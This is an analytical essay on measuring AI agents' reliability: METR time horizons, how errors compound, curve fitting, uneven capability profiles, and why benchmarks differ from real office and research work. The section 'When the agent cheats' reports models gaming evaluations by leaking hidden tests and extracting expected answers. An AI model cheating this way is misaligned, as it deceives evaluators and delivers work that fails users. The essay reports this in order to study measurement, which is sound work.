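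The longest horizon estimates are also very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee. METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's horizon to estimate it, but Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few that were beyond its ability. METR researcher David Rein responded to excitement about the result by writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." On its tracker page, METR treats any estimate above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable.

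METR extended its tests on 20 November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and that others are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

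Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable agents, but the time humans need for them is harder to measure. Having four engineers each spend a month on one task is expensive, so evaluators have to rely more on estimates of how long the work would take. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, doubts that METR could create enough new software tasks of a similar kind to keep measuring horizons through the end of 2026. It also guesses that agents would by then be well past the point of failing half of all 24-hour tasks, a range the measurements no longer covered.

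### Why longer tasks fail more often

A longer task has more steps at which an agent can go wrong. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that agents often struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge that single steps require.

Suppose each step succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then sⁿ, and the number of steps at which this chance falls to 50% is

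n = log 0.5 / log s

| Success rate per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can complete tasks about ten times as long. Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a percentage point to its score on a test of single steps, but doubles the length of task it has an even chance of finishing. If nothing else changed, the error rate per step would have to halve every four months for the time horizon to double at that pace.

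The last column is the relevant one for a strict envelope. An agent with 99.9% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of finishing a job of nearly 700 steps, but the longest job it can finish with 99% reliability is only ten steps.

An agent can recover from some errors, though. If it makes an error on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs 90% of those errors, the rate of lasting errors is 0.1%, and the 50% point moves from 69 steps to 693. Learning to repair nine errors in ten has the same effect in this model as learning to make a tenth as many. The repairs use up some of the step budget, but usually only a small part.

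Whether an agent can recover from an error depends on the kind of work. An office agent that matches a taxi fare to the wrong trip may notice when the totals don't agree, and can then fix it. If it pays the wrong supplier, noticing the mistake doesn't bring the money back. An error that the agent doesn't notice can also cause others, as when a wrong exchange rate near the start of the expense claims makes the converted amount wrong on every foreign receipt after it. The steps are then not independent, so the simple formula no longer applies.

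The tasks in Nguyen and Fithian's data where every run had the same result are a reason to doubt that random slips explain most failures. If they did, an agent that failed a moderately difficult task on one run would usually succeed on others. Many of the failures instead seem to come from something in the task that the agent gets wrong every time, which can happen in a task of any length.

### From half the time to nearly always

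The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticised the 50% time horizon for setting a low bar. The bar is certainly low for delegation, as no firm would keep a bookkeeper who got half the accounts wrong. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* relays figures from a METR risk report of May 2026, which put the best public agents at about 12 hours at 50% and about an hour and a half at 80%. The ratio between the two horizons has stayed roughly constant as both have grown.

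An eightfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is three doublings, so at four months per doubling, agents would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about a year after reaching 50%. The 80% horizon is also measured more precisely at present. Its interval ran from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes, while the interval for the 50% horizon ran from 5 to 61 hours.

But many thresholds are higher than 80%, and extending the curve to 99% to cover them may mislead. In an example from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's older suite, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

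On a logistic curve, going from 50% to 80% success multiplies the odds by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. For this agent, that requires making the task 10.7 times shorter, from 289 minutes to 27. A 99% success rate means odds of 99:1, which takes about 3.3 fourfold steps from 1:1. The task therefore has to be 10.7^3.3, or roughly 2,600, times shorter than 289 minutes, which puts the 99% horizon at about 7 seconds.

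In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

p = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life, h, is the 50% horizon. The formula is the same as the one for compounding step errors, with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a half-life of 289 minutes has a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, which is 69 times shorter.

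| Success rate | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |

The two models give the same task length at 50% reliability because Ord's curve has been set to match there, but at 99% their task lengths differ by a factor of more than 30. With a constant failure rate, halving a short task roughly halves the chance of failure. On this agent's logistic curve, halving the task reduces the odds of failure by only a third, so the task has to be much shorter to reach 99% reliability.

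Ord's model fits poorly even at 80% success, well short of 99%. It predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure of 27 minutes. If we set the half-life to match METR's 80% horizon instead, the half-life drops to 84 minutes, far below METR's 50% horizon. This comparison is a little unfair, since METR reads both horizons off one logistic curve and the 27 minutes is not a separate observation. Still, METR fitted the curve to real successes and failures, and its slope suggests that the success rate falls earlier and then more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict.

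The logistic curve isn't trustworthy at the 99% success level either. It puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about 92% on four-minute tasks, although METR had reported in March 2025 that much weaker models succeeded almost 100% of the time on tasks of under four minutes. The two figures don't directly contradict each other, because the under-four-minute group includes many very short tasks. A few short tasks with faulty checks would flatten the whole curve and reduce the 99% horizon to almost zero. At 99.9%, the curve gives a horizon of about an eighth of a second, which is too short for a person to read the instructions.

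A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same two horizons. An agent might never fail at half of the tasks, whatever their length, and have a half-life of 37 minutes on the rest. Its average success rate would then be 80% at 27 minutes and just over 50% at 289 minutes, as METR found, but its 99% horizon would be about one minute. The assumption that length never matters for half of the tasks is obviously false for tasks that take a year. Still, the example shows that curves can match in the range METR measured and differ greatly at the high success rates a cautious employer needs.

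More data of the same kind may not show which curve is right. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied both kinds of curve to a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The study describes METR's logistic curve as a convenient form rather than an account of how a model's reasoning breaks down. To find out which tasks an agent completes 99% of the time, evaluators have to run hundreds of trials on those tasks instead of relying on the time horizon.

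### When the agent cheats

The horizon also depends on what counts as a success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its June release and found that the result depended heavily on how evaluators detected and treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same scaffold.

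Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 70% if the evaluator counts cheating as success, 40% if cheating counts as failure, and 57% if the evaluator discards the runs where it cheated. The same ten attempts therefore place eight hours within the agent's 50% horizon under the first and third rules, but outside it under the second.

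Cheating should count as failure for anyone who needs the work done. A program that passes its tests because the agent found the answers won't work when a customer uses it. But counting cheating as failure can understate the agent's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly if no shortcut had been available. METR believes the prompts in a scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model may have a longer horizon when its instructions discourage cheating.

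This problem isn't limited to one model. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. Tasks of this length determine the horizons of the best agents, and the suite has few of them. METR can't subtract a standard allowance for cheating, because reviewers catch only the cheating that leaves a recognisable trace, and the rate differs from model to model.

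### Whether human time measures difficulty

A time horizon treats human time as a scale of difficulty for agents. METR's logistic curve goes further and assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, f:

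log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The function f converts human time into difficulty. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, so it can be steep in some places and flat in others. All the AI models share the same f, so a bend in it reflects something about the tasks rather than any one model. A more elaborate version also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and accounts for the fact that repeated runs tend to end the same way.

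The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that stretch, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold increases.

To check that the spline wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions of their model had better average scores than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

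This affects the Claude Opus 4.5 example, because its 80% horizon of 27 minutes is at the upper end of the flat stretch. If 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard as 27-minute tasks, shortening a task within this range would hardly improve the agent's chances of success. Under a logistic curve, its chances would improve steadily as the task got shorter.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also plotted each AI model's ability, α, from their own analysis. Oddly, after rescaling, the abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. METR's chart may thus be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes are wrong. The scale isn't guaranteed to stay nearly straight beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the suite, so the same question arises for METR's new tasks.

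Lewis (2026) makes a broader objection in *General capability*. He argues that we need an interval scale to say that one model was a bigger leap than another. On such a scale, one unit always represents the same amount of improvement, just as one degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. No measure of AI capability has this property, so the shape of a chart may come from the measure rather than the ability. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a good example.

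Lewis's objection is serious for claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down, but it matters less for the capability envelope, which depends only on whether the success rate at a given task reaches the threshold. A manager can use the fact that an agent completes 80% of half-hour tasks without knowing how much better that is than completing 80% of ten-minute ones. The low success rate that Marcus objects to is the bigger problem for the manager.

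The human times also contain errors. In a blog post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in each task's human time, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR sets aside, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some engineers fail is harder than the successful engineers' times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, giving a range of about two to eleven hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

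The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, all the horizons are too, and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would change if the error varied with task length, for instance if METR had given the longest tasks to its fastest engineers. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

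All of this evidence comes from tasks with automatic checks, nearly all of them in software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* both suggest that horizons are shorter on companies' own work. In some fields, task length may barely predict success. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time was a poor guide to AI success on tasks that involve understanding video, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The office agent described earlier is an example. A bookkeeper might take two days to copy a month's invoices and only an hour to reconcile the expense claims, but the expense claims are the job that the agent gets wrong three times in ten.

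## Why the boundary is uneven

The office agent's mixed record is an example of what researchers call jaggedness. An agent's ability is jagged if its success rate varies widely across tasks that people find equally hard.

### The trial that named it

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues introduced the idea of an uneven boundary in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. In 2023, they ran a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, randomly assigning each to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in prompting it. Some of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market, an 18-part task that included brainstorming and writing a press release. The others used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise the head of a fictional clothing company on which of its brands to invest in. The researchers designed the brand problem so that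 GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

On the shoe task, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the work, finished 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher. On the brand task, about 84% of consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with GPT-4, and the lesson in prompting didn't help. Graders still preferred the recommendations written with GPT-4, even when the consultants chose the wrong brand.

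The researchers picked a problem that GPT-4 was bad at, so the trial shows that such problems exist but not how common they are. It also tested people using a model rather than an agent working alone, so a wrong answer from GPT-4 would have done no harm if the consultant ignored it.

The frontier that the trial found is now out of date, and a current model may well solve the brand problem. Generative AI had been available to the public for less than a year when the trial ran (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, 2026), although the peer-reviewed version came out only in March 2026.

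Later trials also found that AI helped with some work and hurt other work. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 adviser. It made no difference on average, but stronger businesses did better and weaker ones did worse, apparently because the weaker ones asked for help with harder problems. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete work on their own projects when they were allowed to use AI tools. They had expected the tools to save time, and afterwards they still believed the tools had. Those tools are out of date too, so the result is better evidence of how people misjudge AI's usefulness than of how AI affects programmers now.

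Agents have improved a great deal since then, but their abilities are still uneven. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at 79% of the tasks its researchers give them in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching training runs, and 25% in writing the software that runs finished models for users. For broader categories between August and October 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure. These are OpenAI's own estimates. If the monitoring tasks are shorter than the others, length would explain part of the gap.

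### Several abilities at once

A natural explanation for jaggedness is that each task needs several abilities, and an agent may be strong in one and weak in another. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, point out that employers can usually assume any adult applicant can remember an instruction and follow a conversation, so they ask only about specialist skills. An AI model may have the specialist knowledge but lack a basic ability that employers don't think to ask about.

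Suppose office work needs only two abilities, using language and keeping track of things that change. We rate workers from 0 to 5 on each ability, and rate each task by the level of each ability it demands. An agent scores 4 for language and 2 for tracking, while a human clerk scores 4 for both. The margin on an ability is the worker's level minus the level the task demands. If the ability with the lowest margin decides the outcome, a worker succeeds whenever that margin is zero or more.

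| Task | Language demanded | Tracking demanded | Clerk's lowest margin | Agent's lowest margin | Agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename scanned receipts by date | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| Soften a blunt letter to a customer | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Keep a stock count through a day of deliveries and returns | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | no |
| Take minutes at a meeting that keeps reversing its decisions | 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 | no |

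The clerk finds the letter and the stock count equally hard, but the agent can do only the letter. Raising the agent's language ability from 4 to 5 wouldn't let it do any more of these tasks, while raising its tracking from 2 to 3 would let it do both of the tasks it can't do yet. A developer could therefore improve a model's scores on language tests for a year without extending the agent's envelope in this office, and then extend it a lot with a small improvement in another ability.

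Real agents succeed with some probability, so researchers use item response models, which come from educational testing. These models estimate the chance that someone with a given ability will answer a question of a given difficulty. METR's logistic curve is essentially an item response model with one ability, in which human time stands for difficulty. A model with several abilities has to combine the margins into a single number, m. If we leave out a constant for the general success rate, the probability of success is then

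p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

One way to combine the margins is to average them, which lets a strength make up for a weakness. Another is to take the lowest. Prunty and colleagues use a formula that covers the range between these two, called a soft minimum:

m = −(1/τ) log[ (1/K) Σ e^(−τ mₖ) ]

Here K is the number of abilities the task requires, mₖ is the margin on ability k, and τ controls how much the weakest ability matters. The formula approaches the average margin as τ approaches zero, and the lowest margin as τ grows. The agent's margins are 1 and 1 on the letter, and 3 and −1 on the stock count.

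| Rule for combining margins | Chance of success on the letter | Chance of success on the stock count |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 73% | 73% |
| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | 73% | 42% |
| Lowest margin | 73% | 27% |

If abilities fully compensate for each other, the agent is equally good at both tasks, and this pair shows no jaggedness. The boundary is therefore uneven only if the agent's profile is uneven and its weaknesses matter more than an average would imply. In people, some abilities can make up for others and some can't. Someone who forgets appointments can compensate by planning carefully, but someone with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive a car without having learned the movements.

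### Measuring an agent's profile

Prunty and colleagues tried to measure such profiles for real models and match them to real jobs. They chose 18 abilities from cognitive science and wrote a scoring guide for each, with scores from 0 (not needed) to 5 (a level few people would reach). GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash used the guides to rate the demands of nearly 20,000 questions from 22 existing benchmarks.

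The raters disagreed so much about two of the 18 abilities that the researchers dropped them. Many of the remaining 16 tended to appear together, because a hard question usually requires high levels of several abilities. When a model fails such a question, nobody can tell which ability it lacked, so the researchers merged the 16 into eight. They then recorded which questions each of six AI models from Google and OpenAI got right, and used an item response model to estimate each AI model's abilities from those results.

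| Ability | Average accuracy on questions that demand it | Average estimated ability (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Information integration and control | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory (memory for events) | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Action planning and simulation | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning (roughly, about causes and uses) | 56.8% | 1.22 |
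| Object permanence (tracking things out of sight) | 45.8% | 0.29 |

The models were strongest in factual knowledge, social cognition and language, and weakest in planning and reasoning about objects. All six had similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next model scored 2.37. If other models share this pattern, replacing one model with another will often leave the same weaknesses.

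The estimated abilities differ much more than the accuracies do. Models were about as accurate on questions that demanded planning as on questions that demanded language, presumably because nearly every question demanded some of both. The unevenness therefore depends heavily on how well the statistical model separates overlapping demands, and it did this least well for the three weakest abilities. It is probably safer to conclude that planning and reasoning about objects are weak as a group than to rely on their exact order.

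To find out which abilities jobs require, the researchers surveyed 410 employees in six fields, from warehousing to programming. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job and designed a "robot helper" for each, dividing 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. The researchers then scored each model's suitability for each activity by averaging its ability scores, weighted by these points.

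Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and the order of the other models changed little. This is slightly disappointing for a method of matching models to tasks, since a buyer would choose the same model every time. Prunty and colleagues attribute the stable ranking to a shared core of abilities, such as planning, memory and language, that employees considered important for almost every activity. The method may also contribute, because employees rated how important an ability was, not how much of it the task demanded. Language might be the most important ability for answering routine complaints even if an ordinary command of it is enough.

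The suitability score also differs from the weakest-ability account because it averages the logarithms of the abilities. A model with a great deal of factual knowledge can therefore get a good score even if it can't plan. The researchers tried other ways of combining abilities, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first for at least 17 of the 18 activities. This shows that the ranking of models is stable, but not whether the best model is good enough for a firm to use.

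The study's accuracy figures come from a simulation. Prunty and colleagues created 20 artificial agents with known profiles, simulated their answers and tried to recover the profiles from those answers. The shapes of the recovered profiles correlated at 0.92 with the true ones, and the method correctly picked the more suitable of two agents 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the answers were simulated under the same assumptions that were used to analyse them. For instance, the researchers chose τ = 1 because it worked well in the simulation, and they leave open whether real tasks behave that way. Nobody has yet compared the suitability scores with success at the employees' actual work.

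The profiles also describe language models on their own, mostly answering written questions. An agent's scaffold could supply some of what a model lacks. For example, a program that records where everything is would remove much of the model's need for object permanence.

### Work without quick feedback

Prunty and colleagues removed some question sets because they couldn't score the answers automatically. This is a common reason for leaving work out of a benchmark, and Naam argues that it biases tests towards clear-cut tasks. All of these measurements could miss a serious weakness in an agent's ability to do work that calls for judgement.

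METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included experiments of this kind. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another experiment, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The philosophy experiment is easier to interpret because it includes a comparison with people. The evaluation design experiment doesn't, so it is hard to judge how bad the result is without knowing how often METR's researchers would find a human colleague's proposal useful. They design evaluations for a living, so their standard is presumably high, and many competent people might also fail to meet it. Still, it is striking that no design passed, given that agents can now do many hours of programming without help.

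Both experiments suggest that an agent's envelope may be much smaller for work whose results can't be checked quickly. One reason is that developers can more easily train a model on work that a computer can mark. Another is that feedback helps the agent while it works. An agent writing a program can run it, see an error and try again, so it may be reliable even if it rarely gets the program right the first time. An agent designing an evaluation gets no error message, so it has to judge the design itself. If its judgement is poor, it may overlook a good idea among its attempts. Such a task could be within the agent's reach, in the sense used earlier, but outside its envelope.

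That explanation is plausible, but two experiments on work relevant to AI research can't establish it for law or management. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He also said much more work is needed.

### Whether the envelope is a region

Words like "boundary" and "region" imply that some tasks are close together and that success at one is evidence about its neighbours. The definition of the envelope doesn't require this, since a set of tasks can be an arbitrary list. If an agent's envelope were an arbitrary list, a firm that tested the agent on invoices from three suppliers would learn nothing about how it handles invoices from a fourth.

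There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two tasks, and the obvious measures work badly. Two instructions with the same meaning should be as close as possible, yet in the Princeton study some agents lost up to a third of their accuracy on GAIA when the researchers rephrased the questions.

Holmström (2026) argues in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* that an agent's success at one step of a job is also weak evidence that it can do another. His example is an agent that handles billing enquiries. It may summarise a customer's records well and classify routine cases well enough, but mishandle an exception with legal or financial consequences. The steps share the same records, vocabulary and screen, so a manager who sees the agent do one well can easily assume that it can do the next. The article is conceptual and contains no new data on how weak the evidence is, but OpenAI's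 figures for monitoring and launching training runs are at least consistent with its argument.

Success on a hard task can be a poor guide to whether an AI will succeed on an easy one. People also tend to assume that anyone who can do the hard task can do the easy one, which is usually true of people. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) found that newer models had improved at questions people consider hard but still made mistakes on easy ones, so users had to check answers at almost every level of difficulty. Those models are now old, and current ones make far fewer simple mistakes.

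These assumptions affect how people use AI. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, based on its answer to another question. They used about 19,000 of these predictions to work out which questions people would trust each model with. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people gave it, because its correct answers had led them to trust it with questions it got wrong.

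Tasks do have positions if we describe them by the abilities they demand, and the envelope is then a true region. In the two-ability example, each task is a point on a graph, with language demand on one axis and tracking demand on the other. If the weakest ability decides the outcome, the agent's envelope is a rectangle containing every task that demands at most 4 for language and at most 2 for tracking. If abilities compensate for each other, the envelope's outer edge is a sloping line instead.

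An agent that succeeds at one task should also succeed at another that requires the same abilities at the same or a lower level. Softening a letter requires at least as much language ability and tracking as renaming receipts, so success with the letter is good evidence that the agent can rename the receipts. It is weak evidence that the agent can do the stock count, which requires less language ability but more tracking. People make mistakes when they rank an agent's tasks by overall difficulty, which is safer to do for a clerk whose abilities are all at about the same level.

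Some evidence from real models supports the reply. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed the method of rating demands that Prunty and colleagues adapted. They used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Their predictions were better than those of systems that used the question's text, especially for kinds of task that hadn't been used to build the predictor. So demand ratings help predict performance on untested tasks from results on tested ones, at least among benchmark questions.

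The ratings can't explain why an agent answers one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly, because both wordings should get the same ratings. The guides also describe what a task demands of a person, but a model may do the task differently. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely on planning and practised procedures while a model may succeed by matching patterns. If so, a program that people find demanding could be easy for the model, and a small change that breaks the pattern could make it hard.

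At present, a profile is more useful for choosing which tasks to test than for deciding whether to rely on an agent. Prunty and colleagues recommend using theirs to find promising tasks to pilot, and say that it doesn't give the probability of success. A profile might suggest that the office agent is more likely to succeed at Portuguese letters than at expense claims, because translation relies on language and the claims require keeping track of many receipts. That would give the firm a reason to test the letters first.

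## Whether test results hold in real work

A firm considering whether to give Portuguese letters to its office agent will probably start with the model developer's published score on a set of office tasks, and hope for a similar result on its own letters. But the score estimates p(t, conditions) for the benchmark's tasks under the benchmark's conditions, while the firm needs p for its own tasks in its own office.

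### How a test differs from a job

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's time horizons are close to useless as evidence about real work. Part of his case comes from METR's own 2025 paper, which lists five differences between METR's tasks and real ones. The second column here gives an office example of each.

| METR's test tasks | An office agent's work |
|---|---|
| A program scores the result | A bookkeeper has to judge whether the expense claims look right |
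| The agent deals with nobody else | A colleague has to send the missing receipt |
| Few tasks limit the use of a resource | The accounts close at five o'clock |
| A single mistake seldom ruins the task | Money paid to the wrong supplier may not come back |
| Little changes unless the agent changes it | New invoices arrive while the agent is working |

An agent at work also lacks context that its colleagues take for granted, such as how the firm handled a similar refund last year. METR describes its two-hour tasks as ones that a new hire or freelancer who doesn't already know the project could finish in two hours. Lee adds that goals can change partway through a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well.

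Most of these differences make real work harder than a test, though a workplace can also make a task easier. A person who sees the office agent about to make a mistake can stop it, which METR's procedure doesn't allow.

METR broke the differences between test tasks and real work down into 16 "messiness factors" and scored every task that takes a person at least a minute. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks there is a strong case for treating this as METR's main result. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure is out of date. Messier tasks are presumably longer too, which may explain some of the failures. But even the messiest of these tasks could be checked automatically, so they were still tidier than most office work.

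Witkin also criticises HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in METR's older suite. He traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used. Eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks, so models may have seen them in training.

He criticizes the human completion times most harshly. They came from about three successful attempts per task, mostly by engineers whom METR's staff knew professionally. METR paid these engineers by the hour, so they earned more if they worked slowly, and human times that are too long make agents look more capable than they are.

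The bonuses that Witkin describes weaken this last point. Suppose an engineer earns $80 an hour on a task that takes people two hours on average. The engineer would earn $320 with bonuses by finishing in one hour, ahead of everyone else, and the same amount by finishing successfully in three hours without being the fastest. Since the total pay was the same, anyone with other work to do had a good reason to hurry.

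### What the companies' records show

Witkin can show that the tests are unrealistic, but not how much difference this makes. We need success rates from real work to measure that. OpenAI and Google published some in the autumn of 2026.

OpenAI's data come from tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents. It counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. OpenAI explains in its September post that it used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have taken, without timing anyone. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

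The November update from OpenAI gives success rates for two lengths of task.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of work mattered more than this difference in length. The figures given earlier, 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that serves models, were the highest and lowest. The Russian technology site ixbt.com also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026).

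Leaving out uncertain outcomes could bias these rates in either direction. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The classifier can also make mistakes. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished may contain errors that take a person a lot of effort to correct, and a classifier could miss them.

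In the September data, people had also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If an agent succeeds at 40% of such tasks but needs help with half of its successes, it completes only 20% unaided. OpenAI describes the November rates as covering tasks that agents completed on their own, so readers should check what each set of figures counts as success before comparing them.

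Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), released with the model in October, concluded that AI wasn't significantly accelerating the company's research and development from end to end, although agents were automating some components. Google based this assessment on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, according to another ixbt.com article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The article also reports that staff delegated 11.9% of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) entirely to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April.

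The same article reports that about 88% of changes still needed human editing, which appears to be the remainder after the 11.9%. If so, it doesn't mean that agents got 88% of changes wrong, because some engineers may have edited code that was already adequate or never tried to hand over the whole job.

### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time in real work. He estimates about 9 minutes for Google, which published success rates by task length for only one period. For OpenAI he estimates 16 minutes, after raising the figure implied by the company's data to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

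He compares these with benchmark-based estimates of nearly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long, and a little over six hours for Google, which is 41 times as long. The estimates come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon has doubled with each gain of about five points on the index, so a model's score gives a rough horizon even if METR hasn't tested it.

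We can check the 16 minutes against the success rates that OpenAI published. If we take the midpoint of each range on a doubling scale (2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes) and draw METR's logistic curve through the two points, we get these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The exact match with Naam's figure is partly luck, because this calculation makes no allowance for impossible requests. It also extrapolates a long way, using tasks of two hours or more to predict success on tasks of a few minutes. But it suggests that his figure is about right for OpenAI's data and doesn't depend on an unusual adjustment.

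The calculation also bears on Naam's second claim, that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted. In the table, the 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, close to the pace METR has measured. So whether progress in real work is keeping up with the benchmarks depends heavily on the success rate one chooses.

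### What could explain the gap

A factor of 33 is large, but several differences between the two measurements could contribute to it.

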